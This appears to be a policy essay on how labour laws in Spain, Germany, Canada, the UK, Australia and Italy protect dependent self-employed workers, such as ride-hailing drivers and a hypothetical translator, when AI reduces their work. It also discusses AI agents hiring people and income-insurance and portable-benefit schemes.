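Ride-hailing drivers now compete with driverless taxis in several American cities. Earlier in 2026, Waymo, the largest operator, was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week, according to Quartz. The evidence on drivers' earnings is mixed. Tidmarsh (2026), in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, reports that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The data came from Gridwise, which tracks drivers' earnings.

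In San Francisco, by contrast, drivers earned 16% more per quarter in mid-2026 than two years earlier, according to Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*. The median price passengers paid stayed at US$16.95, but the platforms' median fee per trip fell from US$3.10 to US$1.64. In Los Angeles the platforms' fee rate hardly changed. Gridwise cautions that its comparison cannot separate the effect of driverless cars from other changes in these cities. Average earnings can also rise when some drivers quit, because they drop out of the average.

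Pay floors for engaged time do not help a driver who gets fewer trips. If a Californian driver is logged in for ten hours and engaged for six, the hourly part of the floor comes to US$121.68. If driverless cars take a third of the trips, engaged time falls to four hours and the hourly part to US$81.12 for the same ten hours logged in, and the platform still complies with the law.

### Rights that depend on an ending

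Spain gives its TRADE workers the most explicit protection when a contract ends. A client must give notice to end the contract for a justified reason, and owes compensation if it has no such reason. BOE's *Real Decreto 197/2009* (2009) lets the two sides set the notice period and compensation in the contract. If they have not set an amount, a court considers factors such as the time left on the contract and what the worker had invested. The law has no provision on whether replacing a person with AI is a justified reason. A client would call it an ordinary economic decision, and the worker could answer that this reasoning would justify almost any dismissal.

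Spain also has a cessation benefit for the self-employed, similar to unemployment benefit. It pays 70% of the income the person has paid contributions on, for between four months and two years. TRADE workers qualify when the contract with their main client ends, but they generally cannot keep working for others while they receive it.

Canadian courts require clients to give dependent contractors reasonable notice of termination, or pay in its place. In *Keenan v Canac Kitchens* (2016), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld 26 months' notice for a couple who had installed kitchens for one company for decades. An employee can also treat a drastic pay cut as a dismissal. A dependent contractor could try the same argument if orders fell, but would have to show that the client had promised a certain amount of work.

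Australian platform workers can challenge the closure of their account, or a change to their access so severe that they can in effect no longer work. If driverless cars take half of a driver's trips but the account stays open, the driver has no such change to challenge.

German employee-like persons are entitled to notice when a contract ends, and some collective agreements at public broadcasters also require the station to give notice before it substantially reduces a freelancer's work. The second requirement is the closest any of these systems comes to addressing falling orders, but it applies only to people covered by such an agreement.

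British limb (b) workers have no statutory right to notice or redundancy pay, but they may benefit from another part of the Employment Rights Act 2025. It will require employers to offer guaranteed hours to people who regularly work more than their contract promises, and the government plans to start this in 2027. This could help a courier who works fixed shifts, but it is unclear what a platform would have to guarantee to a driver who logs in at will.

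Employees are better protected against falling orders because their contract normally fixes their hours and pay. A firm that wants 60% less text from a salaried translator has to renegotiate the contract or dismiss the translator, and the translator has rights in either case.

### A translator who loses 60% of her orders

Suppose a self-employed translator earns €32,000 a year from one client, which is 80% of her income, and €8,000 from several others. The main client then starts translating routine documents with AI, sends her only the difficult ones, and cuts her orders by 60%. She now earns €12,800 from that client and €20,800 in total. Her income has fallen by almost half, and the main client's share of it has dropped to 61.5%.

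That share is below Spain's 75% threshold and above Germany's 50% threshold. If her other income stays the same, she falls below the Spanish threshold once the client cuts its orders by more than a quarter. She reaches the German threshold only after a cut of three-quarters.

It is unclear when she loses TRADE status in Spain, because the 2009 decree says which income counts but not over what period. If the cut takes effect in January, the client's share of her income is 61.5% for that month, but the share over the previous twelve months doesn't drop below 75% until June. The decree also accepts the latest tax return as evidence, and the translator's would show 80% until she files the next one in the spring of the following year.

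She cannot keep relying on the old return, because every TRADE contract must include the worker's promise to tell the client in writing if her economic dependence changes. The client may ask for proof at most once every six months. The two sides can agree in advance which terms apply once she no longer qualifies. If they haven't, the client can argue that her protection has ended.

This gives the client a way to avoid paying compensation. If it ends the contract in January, it may owe compensation. If it cuts the orders in January and ends the contract in the autumn, it can first ask the translator to prove that she still earns at least 75% of her income from it. She could keep her status only by turning down other work. With €12,800 from the main client, she may earn at most about €4,270 elsewhere, so she would have to give up nearly half of her orders from other customers.

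The cessation benefit does not cover her either. Her contract has not ended, and she is not making a loss, because a translator has few costs. Since 2023 Spain has also paid a partial benefit to self-employed people who carry on working, but one condition is that their income has fallen by 75%, and hers has fallen by 48%.

In Germany she remains an employee-like person, because more than half of her income, averaged over six months, would still come from one client. She keeps her four weeks of paid holiday, but her holiday pay is based on her fees, so it drops from about €2,460 to €985. If she finds new customers and gets back to €40,000, the main client's share falls to 32% and she loses the paid holiday.

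| | How the law measures dependence over time | Her status after the cut | Remedy for the lost €19,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | No fixed period; proof at most every six months | Probably lost | None, unless the contract promised a volume of work |
| Germany | Average of six months if income is unpredictable | Kept | None by statute |
| Ontario (courts) | The whole history of the relationship | Probably kept | Possible, if the cut amounts to ending the contract |
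| United Kingdom | No income test | Unchanged | None |
| Australia | No income test; covers only work through a platform | Unchanged, if she had it | None while her account is open |

Ontario's method suits her best. The couple in the Canac case had begun to work for a competitor when Canac's orders slowed, and Canac argued that they no longer depended on it. The court considered the whole relationship, not just its last years. Spain could adopt a similar rule by measuring the share of a worker's income that came from the client over, say, the two years before the client first reduced its orders.

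### Is it still personal service?

The translator may use AI herself, as 21 of the 30 freelancers in Hasan's study did. One web developer in the study said that she no longer wrote 40% of her code. Most intermediate categories require personal service, but the leading cases on that requirement concern human substitutes.

The simplest view is that an AI agent is a tool. It is not a person in law, so it cannot be a substitute, an employee or a subcontractor. A translator who checks and corrects a machine's draft is still translating, just as a plumber with a power drill is still doing the plumbing. On this view, she meets the German condition of working largely without employees even if she uses ten agents at once.

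The opposing argument depends on what she has promised, as does the British definition of a worker. If the contract lets an agent do the whole job and she only forwards the result, she has promised a translation but not her own work. In Spain, TRADE workers may not subcontract any part of the work to third parties, according to the BOE. Subscribing to translation software has never looked like subcontracting, but an AI company that receives the documents and returns a finished text does much the same thing as a subcontractor.

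Courts could reasonably decide that someone who uses AI still gives personal service if they select, check and correct the output and have to answer for mistakes, but not if they only pass it on. This distinction would be hard to enforce, because the client sees the same text either way.

Firms may also exploit the uncertainty. Deliveroo's riders' union lost its case because the substitution clause in the riders' contracts was genuine, although few riders used it. A clause that lets freelancers delegate any task to an AI agent would be much easier to defend, because many freelancers do delegate. The firm could still direct and monitor the work as closely as before. The British government's proposed emphasis on control would narrow this loophole.

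It also matters who supplies the AI. If the translator pays for her own agents, can choose among them and earns more by running them well, she looks more like a business than Foodora's couriers, who could earn more only by working harder or faster. If the client makes her work inside its own AI system, which assigns each paragraph and records every correction, she might be an employee, because the system resembles the Glovo app, which Spain's Supreme Court regarded as the essential equipment.

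### An AI agent that hires people

An AI agent can also hire and manage a worker. Suppose the owner of a small drinks company tells an agent to find out how shops display her products. The agent advertises the job on a freelance website, picks a man with good reviews, tells him which shops to visit and in what order, rejects two blurred photographs and pays him, while the owner sees only a report.

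The agent cannot be the employer, because an AI system cannot hold rights and duties or sign a contract for itself. In principle, any agreement it makes with the man binds the company that uses it. Germany's Federal Labour Court used similar reasoning when it attributed the incentives in the crowdworker's app to the company.

For one afternoon's work, the man is self-employed and the drinks company is his customer. If the agent keeps hiring him for 20 hours a week and prescribes each step, he looks much like the German crowdworker, and the drinks company may have an employee without knowing it. Even if the owner never decided to direct him, she chose to delegate the job, and an employer who leaves everything to a careless manager is still the employer. If her ignorance were a defence, a company could avoid employment law by checking its software less.

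The company that developed the AI model is a less likely employer, because it neither receives the photographs nor pays for the work. It becomes a more likely one if it sells the finished service. If it offers shelf reports for a fixed price and its agent recruits and instructs the people who take the pictures, it is in much the same position as Uber.

The hardest case is one AI agent that buys labour for many customers. Suppose an AI bookkeeping service serves 300 small firms and hires the same woman to sort out missing receipts for all of them. If each firm is legally her client, none provides more than a fraction of 1% of her income, so she is independent on paper. But the service decides how much work she gets and what it pays. A court could treat the service as her client, as the British Supreme Court did with Uber. An income threshold works only once someone has decided who her client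 is.

The EU's rules on algorithms would cover the bookkeeping service if it counts as a platform, but probably not the drinks company, which uses the agent only for itself. The man with the camera could still invoke the GDPR if the agent alone rejected him and the decision had a serious effect on him. He would first need the name of the company behind the agent. Requiring agents to disclose it before anyone accepts a job would cost very little.

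### Income insurance and portable benefits

Income insurance and portable benefits are meant to address the translator's €19,200 loss, which better definitions would not make up. Income insurance pays people when their earnings fall. Portable benefits are savings or insurance that belong to the worker, with each client paying a share.

Spain's cessation benefit is a form of income insurance, but it is designed for cases where the work ends or nearly collapses. Germany lets some self-employed people stay in unemployment insurance if they apply within three months of starting their business, which is usually too early to know whether AI will affect them. Letting people join later would cause a different problem, because those who expected to lose their clients would be the first to join.

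Italy's ISCRO benefit responds directly to falling income. It covers freelancers who pay into the special pension fund and have no other compulsory pension scheme. They qualify if their income from self-employment has dropped below 70% of the average of the two previous years, and they do not have to show that a contract ended or why they lost work. The benefit pays between about €250 and €800 a month for six months, and contributions of 0.35% of income fund it.

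The translator would pass the income test, since €20,800 is 52% of her earlier €40,000. But ISCRO also has an income ceiling of roughly €12,000, so she would get nothing. The ceiling in effect makes ISCRO a form of poverty relief, and a scheme for displaced professionals would need a much higher one.

An insurance scheme could pay half of any loss beyond the first 20% of income, for one year. The translator's loss exceeds that 20% by €11,200, so she would receive €5,600. If one member in twenty had such a claim each year, each member would pay €280, or 0.7% of a €40,000 income. But AI can reduce incomes across a whole occupation at once. If half of the members were translators in the same position, each member would pay €2,800. The scheme therefore has to cover the self-employed as a whole, including plumbers and hairdressers, who may ask why they should pay for it. It also has to deal with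 people who can influence their own income, for example by sending a December invoice in January.

Portable benefits avoid most of these problems because people draw on money paid in for their own work. Singapore's pension contributions follow this principle. In a pilot that began in Pennsylvania in 2024, DoorDash paid 4% of many couriers' pre-tip earnings into savings accounts. Platforms like the idea partly because it leaves their workers self-employed, which is why some unions distrust it.

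At 4%, clients would pay €1,600 a year for the translator while she earns €40,000. After five years she would have €8,000, enough to replace her lost €1,600 a month for five months. Someone who started freelancing last year would have almost nothing, and many of Hasan's interviewees expected AI to replace beginners first.

The contributions also shrink with the work. The main client used to pay €1,280 a year into her account and now pays €512, because it contributes nothing for the documents that its AI translates. A legislator could charge the client a levy on its AI spending to make up the missing €768. By Stevens's estimates, though, the AI that replaces €19,200 of freelance work costs between €576 and €5,760, so the levy would have to be between about 13% and 133% of that spending.
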